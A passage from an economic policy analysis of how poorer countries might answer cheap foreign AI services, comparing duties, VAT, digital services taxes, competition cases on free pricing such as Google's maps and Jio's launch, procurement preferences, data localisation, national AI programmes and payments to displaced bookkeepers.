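Kenya sold about $340 million of clothing a year to the United States under the programme, and Rwanda about $1.5 million. If the ordinary American duty on clothing averaged around 16 per cent, losing the preference would have cost Kenya's exporters and their customers about $54 million a year. It would have cost Rwanda's only about $240,000, which is largely why Rwanda was able to keep its duty.

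Its clothing factories did not automatically take over the market, though, because smugglers brought in bales from neighbouring countries and many shoppers turned to cheap new clothes from China. Someone avoiding a duty on AI would not need to carry anything over a border.

The American complaint came from an industry of small dealers and charities. AI suppliers are among the most valuable companies in the world, and USTR has already pushed for duty-free digital trade on their behalf, so a country that taxed them should expect at least as strong a response. The countries freest to impose such a tax are those that, like Rwanda in 2018, sell little to the United States. Many of them are also small and poor, with few local firms that could replace the foreign service.

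## Taxes, competition law, procurement and support for local suppliers

A duty on foreign AI is hard to collect and may provoke American retaliation. The alternatives mostly carry less legal risk, because a government can apply them equally to local and foreign firms or pay local firms directly. Each deals with only part of the problem. Cash payments, for example, can help a bookkeeper who has lost clients but not a hospital whose AI supplier has cut it off.

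### Value-added tax on foreign subscriptions

Value-added tax (VAT) is a tax on consumption. Each registered business charges VAT on its sales and deducts the VAT it paid on its purchases, so the final buyer bears the cost. More than 100 countries apply VAT or a similar tax to digital services from abroad. The foreign seller registers with the local tax office, adds the tax to consumers' bills and pays it to that office. Business customers usually report the tax themselves.

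Indonesia began requiring foreign digital companies to collect value-added tax in 2020. In 2024 the tax raised about 8.4 trillion rupiah ($530 million), around 0.4 per cent of the country's tax revenue, from only about 200 companies. The tax office added OpenAI to its list of collectors in late 2025. India charges 18 per cent. If the price of ChatGPT Go there, 399 rupees a month, includes the tax, about 61 rupees of it goes to the government.

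VAT protects hardly any local suppliers. In the second invented country, a 10 per cent VAT would raise the price of the foreign bookkeeping service from $2 to $2.20, while the cheapest local bookkeeper charges $4. The tax would bring in about $27,800 a month, little more than a quarter of the $100,000 in tax the government could lose on bookkeepers' fees. The government would recover some of the rest when clients spend their savings on other taxed goods.

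Charging foreign sellers VAT removes one unfair advantage, since a seller that doesn't pay it can undercut a local firm that does. The tax is also easy to defend in a trade dispute if local firms pay the same rate.

### Taxes on revenue, and why free services pay almost nothing

A company with customers in a country but no office there usually owes it no profit tax. Digital services taxes, like those in France and the United Kingdom, apply to local revenue instead. The United Kingdom's 2 per cent tax raised £358 million in its first year. Both taxes were designed for advertising, search, social media and online marketplaces, so they mostly don't cover chatbot subscriptions.

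Kenya and Nigeria cast a wider net. They treat a foreign company with enough local digital business as having a "significant economic presence", assume that a fixed share of its turnover is profit, and tax that:

tax = local turnover × assumed profit share × tax rate

Kenya introduced a 1.5 per cent digital services tax in 2021 and replaced it in December 2024 with a significant economic presence tax. Under the new tax, 10 per cent of a company's turnover is treated as profit and taxed at 30 per cent, so the company pays 3 per cent of turnover. In 2025 Kenya removed an exemption for companies with small local sales. Nigeria has had a similar rule since 2020. Its tax office has assumed a profit of 20 per cent of turnover, which at the same 30 per cent rate comes to a tax of 6 per cent of turnover. A new Nigerian tax law, in effect since January 2026, keeps the concept of significant presence.

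An AI company that loses money would still owe these taxes, because the formula ignores its actual costs. But the tax falls as the price falls, so it is lightest on the sellers accused of dumping. At Nigeria's rate, a supplier that charged $5 for the bookkeeping service would owe 30 cents per client, one that charged $2 would owe 12 cents, and one that gave it away would owe nothing, because it would have no turnover to tax.

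The tax base can be small, as it is in India. According to Inc42's *Jio Moment In AI Race?*, Indian users spent $8 million on ChatGPT subscriptions between 2023 and the summer of 2025. A 6 per cent tax on that spending would have raised $480,000, or about half a cent for each of the 100 million weekly users OpenAI reported in India in early 2026.

Free services can escape consumption taxes because the provider receives nothing in return. India's tax department sent Airtel a demand for 2.44 billion rupees over free calls it allowed its employees. A tribunal threw the demand out because Airtel had received nothing for the calls, and the Supreme Court agreed, according to BasisPoint Insight's *SC Upholds Tribunal Order Quashing ₹2.44 Billion Tax Demand Against Bharti Airtel*. Italy's tax office took the opposite view when it demanded about €890 million in VAT from Meta, arguing that people pay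 for Facebook with their data. Meta contested the claim, and a poorer country would probably struggle to win such an argument against a company with no local office.

Revenue taxes make more sense once AI companies earn substantial income from local users, for example from advertising. Until then, these taxes raise very little money and expose a country to American tariff threats like those France and India faced.

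### How authorities test a price of zero

Competition law deals with below-cost pricing more directly. Authorities usually compare a company's revenue from a product with two measures of cost. Average avoidable cost is what the company would have saved by not supplying the product for a while. Long-run incremental cost also includes the fixed costs specific to that product, such as development. A dominant company whose revenue is below average avoidable cost is presumably trying to exclude its rivals. If its revenue falls between the two measures, the authority needs evidence of a plan to eliminate rivals. The price is normally lawful if revenue exceeds long-run incremental cost.

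A free product can pass this test if it brings in money some other way. The French mapping company Bottin Cartographes sued Google in 2009 for letting businesses put Google maps on their websites for free. A Paris court awarded Bottin €500,000 in 2012, according to Competition Policy International's *Google wins court decision vs Evermaps*. Google appealed, and the appeal court asked France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, for advice.

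The authority counted all the revenue from the product, including the paid version and charges for heavy use of the free one. It left out most of the cost of collecting the maps, because Google would have collected them anyway for its own website. It examined 20 tests covering 2010 to 2013, with costs worked out for France, the European Union and the world. Revenue exceeded long-run incremental cost in 18 of them and fell between the two thresholds in the other two, both for France in 2010. Google won the appeal in 2015.

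The figures came from consultants Google had hired. The authority checked their method but did not audit the accounts, and Bottin offered no figures of its own. There were no cost data for the years before 2010, when a loss was most likely. But the authority also doubted predation because at least sixteen companies had launched competing map tools since 2006, and Bottin had never made a loss on its own.

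An AI company could use much of this reasoning. It would have trained its model with or without Indian customers, so a test of its Indian business would largely exclude the cost of training. The foreign bookkeeping service sells for $2 and costs $1 per client to provide. Its dumping margin under trade law is 150 per cent, yet it would comfortably pass the first threshold and might pass the second.

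OpenAI would find the free year of ChatGPT Go harder to defend. Each answer costs money to compute, whereas showing one more map costs very little. The French tests also compared revenue and cost one year at a time, and a plan that brought in almost no money in its first year would probably fail them, even if subscribers later made up the loss. OpenAI would have to persuade the authority to look at several years together or to count its paying customers in other countries.

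### Jio's free launch

India has ruled on a similar giveaway. Reliance Jio, a new mobile operator backed by one of the country's largest conglomerates, launched in September 2016 with calls and data that stayed free into 2017. Airtel complained to the Competition Commission of India (CCI). Its strongest argument was that Jio had to pay other operators 14 paise per minute for calls to their networks, so each of those free calls carried an avoidable cost.

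India's competition commission dismissed Airtel's complaint against Jio on 9 June 2017 without deciding whether Jio's prices were below cost (MediaNama, *Here's why CCI dismissed Airtel's complaint against Jio*, 2017). Indian law prohibits predatory pricing only by a dominant company, and Jio had 6.4 per cent of mobile subscribers, compared with Airtel's 23.5 per cent. Airtel wanted the commission to look only at 4G services, where Jio had 72 million users, but the commission defined the market as all mobile services. It added that Jio would not be dominant even in 4G, given its rivals' established positions. It also held that an entrant's short-term free offers were an ordinary way to win customers from big incumbents. It dismissed a second complaint six days later.

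*C Shanmugam and Manish Gandhi vs. Reliance Jio Infocomm Ltd* (2017), an analysis by the Indian consumer group CUTS International, accepts that the commission applied the law correctly but finds the law too narrow. Jio had won its 6.4 per cent in about four months. By June 2017 it had passed 10 per cent and was carrying 85 per cent of the country's mobile data. CUTS International suggests restricting abusive conduct that could lead to dominance, which would let the commission act before a company becomes dominant.

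Later events support both sides. Two of Jio's rivals went bankrupt, others merged, and Jio became the largest operator in India. Three private companies now have most of the market, and Jio raised its prices by 12 to 25 per cent in July 2024. But a gigabyte of data, which cost more than 200 rupees before Jio arrived, still costs around 10 rupees. Banning the free offer would have protected some weak, heavily indebted operators and kept hundreds of millions of people paying high prices for longer.

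India's telecom regulator also tried to define predatory pricing, in a 2018 rule that covered only operators that had more than 30 per cent of a market and charged less than average variable cost. A tribunal struck the rule down, calling the threshold an "unnecessary abdication of its regulatory powers", according to NDTV's *TDSAT sets aside TRAI order on predatory pricing*. In July 2017 the competition commission rejected a predatory pricing complaint against the taxi app Ola because Ola was not dominant in Bengaluru, and an appeal tribunal later agreed.

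### Complaints about free AI subscriptions

No complaint about the free AI subscriptions seems to have become a published CCI case by early December 2026. But the commission's October 2025 study of AI found that 22 per cent of the Indian AI start-ups surveyed saw a risk of predatory pricing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Antitrust Watchdog Flags Algorithmic Collusion Risk, Urges Self-Audits*. More than a third worried that AI could help companies collude. In September 2026 the commission's head, Ravneet Kaur, warned that AI could worsen discriminatory pricing and self-preferencing, according to Rediff's *CCI Chairperson Flags AI Risks In Digital Markets* (2026).

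A complainant would find it easier than Airtel did to show that prices are below cost. The Competition Commission of India's 2025 rules keep average variable cost as the usual benchmark but also allow long-run incremental cost, which can include money already spent on a product. In its *General Statement* (2025), the commission confirms that a complainant need not show that the company could recoup its losses, and says it will judge digital markets case by case.

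The obstacle is still proving that a company is dominant. Perplexity is plainly not. OpenAI might be, if the Competition Commission treated chatbots as a market separate from search. A case against Google would probably have the best chance, because of its strength in search and phone software. Indian law forbids a company to use dominance in one market to enter another, and a free Gemini plan might break that rule.

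The phone companies' bundles raise a separate issue. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a firm that sells two products for 100 rupees each, or both for 150, against a rival that makes only the second. One test subtracts the whole 50-rupee discount from the price of the second product, which leaves an effective price of 50 rupees. The bundle is suspect if the product costs more than that to supply. A free AI plan added to a phone plan has an effective price of zero, so it fails the test however little the AI costs to run. The complainant would still have to show that a dominant firm was shutting out rivals. NLIU's *Material Influence in the Age of AI* (2026), a law school commentary, doubts that this could be shown for Airtel's Perplexity offer, because customers didn't have to accept it and could still use ChatGPT or Gemini.

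Competition law is a reasonable way to deal with below-cost pricing by a company that already controls a market, but it is poorly suited to a price war among several rich entrants. It is also slow, as Bottin's case took six years and an AI model is out of date in about a year.

### Rules on buying and using AI

Governments can also favour local suppliers when they buy goods and services. Under an Indian order of 2017, a supplier whose product has at least 50 per cent local content can win all or part of many public contracts by matching the lowest bid, if its original bid was no more than 20 per cent higher. If a foreign company bids 100 rupees and an Indian one bids 118, the Indian company can win by lowering its price to 100. The government pays no more than it would have, but prices could rise if the rule discourages foreign companies from bidding.

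Local content rules in government procurement are one of the better ways to preserve learning that local firms would otherwise lose. A local firm that automates a tax office's letters is paid while it learns which mistakes matter. An Indian company that adds its own software to a foreign model could plausibly meet the local content threshold, so the rule need not stop it from using good models. The legal risk is low because GATS exempts government purchases from its main obligations, and few poorer countries have joined the WTO's separate agreement on procurement.

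Local-content rules for private sales are riskier. In October 2024 Indonesia blocked sales of the iPhone 16 because Apple had not met its 40 per cent requirement. Apple promised investments that officials put at more than $300 million, and the phone went on sale the following April. Indonesia could bargain with access to a market of about 280 million people. If a small country imposed a similar rule on a chatbot, the provider might withdraw the service instead of complying.

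Data localisation requires companies to store or process certain data inside the country. India imposed it on payment records in 2018, and in 2021 its central bank barred Mastercard from taking on new customers for nearly a year because the company had not complied. For AI, such a rule could push suppliers to run models on local computers, which would keep working if undersea cables failed. It would give much less protection against sanctions, since an American company must obey an American order wherever its servers are.

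Users pay for data localisation through higher computing prices. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that favours free trade, estimated in 2014 that localisation rules enacted or proposed at the time would cost India 0.1 per cent of its GDP, Indonesia 0.5 per cent and Vietnam 1.7 per cent. These simulated figures are probably too high, but the ranking makes sense because small countries have fewer users to share the cost of a data centre. A narrower rule covering health, tax and payroll records would provide most of the security benefit for much less money.

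Professional licensing is the least visible of these measures. Suppose the second invented country required a licensed bookkeeper to sign every set of AI-made accounts, for a fee of $3. As with a $3 duty, clients would pay $5 instead of $2 and lose $397,500 a month. But licence holders would receive the $325,000 that the duty would have raised for the treasury. This would raise the incomes of some displaced workers, mostly the better qualified ones. The requirement is worth its cost only if the signature catches mistakes, which is more likely for a drug prescription than for a small shop's accounts.

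### What public money has bought

India's AI mission is the largest programme in a poorer country that tries to cover the whole industry. In March 2024 the government approved 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.2 billion, over five years. Computing gets 44 per cent of the money, start-up finance 19 per cent, training 9 per cent and data sets 2 per cent. By late 2025 the mission had contracted more than 38,000 chips, which companies and universities could rent at subsidised rates averaging around 65 rupees an hour. Spending has been slower, and the government cut the 2025–26 budget from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion.

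Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, received one of the biggest awards, a subsidy of nearly 1 billion rupees for the use of 4,096 chips. In February 2026 it released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. It now plans to build a model with more than a trillion parameters and sell it at a fifth of global rivals' prices, according to Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*.

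In November 2026 Sarvam also began selling access to Chinese open-weight models, which angered people online (Deccan Chronicle, *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash*, 2026). According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, the government replied that its help had paid for developing Indian models, and Sarvam said the new service ran on chips bought with private money. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame the policy more than the company, because they think India has backed a few champions without building the industry around them.

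The critics may be objecting to the wrong thing. Neither Beijing nor Washington can remotely switch off a Chinese model running on Sarvam's machines in India. For a bank worried about losing access, such a model may be as useful as an Indian one, and it cost the public nothing to train.

Smaller programmes have mostly ended up adapting models that others trained.

| Project | Budget | What it produced |
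|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION, Singapore, for South-East Asian languages | About $52 million, shared with related work | First models trained from scratch, later ones adapted from Meta, Google and Alibaba models |
| Latam-GPT, led from Chile | About $550,000 | A Spanish and Portuguese model adapted from a 70-billion-parameter Meta model, released in February 2026 |
| African Next Voices, in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa | $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation | About 9,000 hours of recorded speech in 18 languages |

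Singapore is rich, but its experience is informative because it tried both training models from scratch and adapting existing ones, and moved toward adapting. GoTo, an Indonesian technology company, built its own Indonesian models on Singapore's SEA-LION. Nigeria took the cheaper route of adapting an existing model from the start. Its N-ATLAS, released in September 2025, adapts a small Meta model to Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian English. It is unclear how many businesses use any of these models in place of ChatGPT, and developers learn little from a public model that few people use.

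The speech recordings look like the best value, at about $240 an hour. They produce learning spillovers that private firms have little reason to pay for, and they remain useful after any one model is replaced.

Credit for local application firms addresses a different failure, their difficulty in raising outside money. According to ELP's *CCI publishes a market study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition* (2025), Indian AI start-ups depend mainly on their own money, partly because investors have no good way to value them. A firm that loses $1 million a year for five years and then earns $1 million every year after that is not worth funding at 25 per cent interest. At 12 per cent it is, because its losses are worth $3.6 million today and its profits $4.7 million. If the government guarantees three-quarters of each loan and one borrower in ten defaults completely, $100 million of lending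 costs it $7.5 million. The cost rises quickly if banks use the guarantee to offload their riskiest borrowers.

### The argument over sovereignty

Supporters of AI sovereignty want a country to control the AI it depends on, from chips to models. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, warns that India could otherwise become a "digital colony" (Hindustan Times, *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'*, 2026). His company would gain from a policy based on that warning, but the concern is fair, as Nayara Energy's week without Microsoft services showed.

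Critics answer that sovereignty of this kind is expensive and does not work. India's five-year AI budget would pay for about eleven days of Anthropic's computing at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Most of the money would also go to American chips, so the country would depend on foreign hardware instead of a foreign model. Firms that had to use a weaker national model would lose some of the benefit of AI, and a quarrel with a major power could cut off the country's access to better models.

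A country can buy partial independence quite cheaply. Chips already in a data centre keep working after an export ban, though not forever. A government with enough of them to run open-weight models for its hospitals, payments and tax system for a year or two is insured against the worst case without having to match the most advanced models. The critics are mostly right about training national frontier models, but much less so about hosting existing ones. Part of India's spending on chips is useful under either view, which is a reason not to judge the programme by Sarvam's models alone.

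### Free AI from the government

South Korea's science ministry has chosen three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, to give every citizen free and unlimited use of AI services built mainly on Korean models. Testing began in September 2026, and a full launch is planned for the end of the year. TechRadar's *‘Other governments will be watching this closely’* reports that the government is supplying 512 Nvidia chips in 2026 and plans to subsidise running costs from 2027. It argues that governments should aim for broad access and drop the promise of unlimited use.

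That promise looks hard to keep. The country has about 52 million people and one of these chips for every 100,000 of them, so the companies will have to supply most of the capacity. If the service proves popular, the subsidy will grow every year.

Public provision reduces dependence if the models are domestic. It also gives Korean developers many users to learn from, which fits Melitz's argument for protection. But a start-up selling a study app in Seoul, like one in Delhi, has to compete with a free rival, and in Seoul the rival is now funded by Korean taxpayers. Few poorer countries have domestic models good enough to copy the scheme, but they could buy access for particular uses. At 5 cents a shop, the model's part of the monthly accounts for all 140,000 firms in the second invented country would cost $7,000.

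### Paying the people who lose

Compensation is the most direct remedy for lost income. In the second invented country, buyers gain $960,000 a month, while about 5,000 bookkeepers lose a total of $300,000 a month, or $60 each on average. Paying each bookkeeper $60 a month for two years would cost $7.2 million, less than half of the country's net gain of $15.8 million over that period. VAT on the foreign service would cover less than a tenth of that cost, so most of the money would have to come from general taxes.

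Mexico's farm payments after NAFTA, which came to at least $20 billion, are a precedent for supporting local producers against cheap imports. The government expected cheap American maize to push many small farmers off the land, according to the Wilson Center. Under Procampo, farmers could receive payments without selling anything, so the programme reached many who grew maize only to eat. Elisabeth Sadoulet, Alain de Janvry and Benjamin Davis found that each peso paid to farmers on communal land raised their income by between 1.5 and 2.6 pesos, because it let them buy fertiliser and seed they could not otherwise afford.

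Procampo's weakness was its targeting. It missed most of the poorest farmers and, because it paid by the hectare, gave the most to the largest farms. It also did little for landless labourers and people who had moved to the city.

Bookkeepers and tutors who lose work to AI are harder for a government to identify than farms. A register of licensed accountants would leave out the clerk who does the books for six market stalls. Togo dealt with a similar problem during the pandemic by using the occupations recorded on its voter roll to decide which informal workers qualified for aid, then paying them over their mobile phones. A government could instead pay all poor households, which costs more but would also reach a transcriber in Nairobi whose clients were abroad. Kenya would have to finance that payment without any matching gain to its own buyers.

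The best recent evidence on retraining is encouraging, despite its mixed reputation. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared American workers whose applications for trade adjustment aid went to stricter officials with those whose applications went to more lenient ones. He found that workers who got the aid earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years. The programme paid for long courses and supported people while they studied. A poorer country would need the money to do the same, and employers with jobs to fill.

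### The measures compared

| Measure | Harm it addresses | Main cost | Legal and trade risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAT on foreign services | Lost tax revenue | Slightly higher prices | Low if local firms pay it too |
| Digital services and significant-presence taxes | Lost tax revenue, but hardly any from free services | Higher prices, complex rules | High, mainly American tariffs |
| Competition cases | Below-cost pricing by a dominant supplier | Years of litigation, fewer discounts | Low if the law treats all firms alike |
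| Preference in public tenders | Lost learning | Fewer bidders, perhaps worse services | Low for countries outside the procurement agreement |
| Data localisation | Part of dependence, mainly cable failures | Dearer computing, worst in small countries | Moderate, higher where trade deals protect data flows |
| Licensing | Lost income of licence holders | Same loss to buyers as a duty | Moderate if it excludes foreign suppliers |
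| Shared computing | Dependence, some lost learning | Tens of millions to over a billion dollars | Low to moderate |
| Language data and adapted models | Lost learning | From about half a million dollars | Low |
| Loan guarantees | Lost learning, where banks misjudge good firms | Defaults | Low to moderate if only local firms qualify |
| Free public AI | Dependence, if the models run locally | A subsidy that grows with use | Low, but it can undercut local start-ups |
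| Payments and retraining | Lost income | $300,000 a month for the bookkeepers | Very low |
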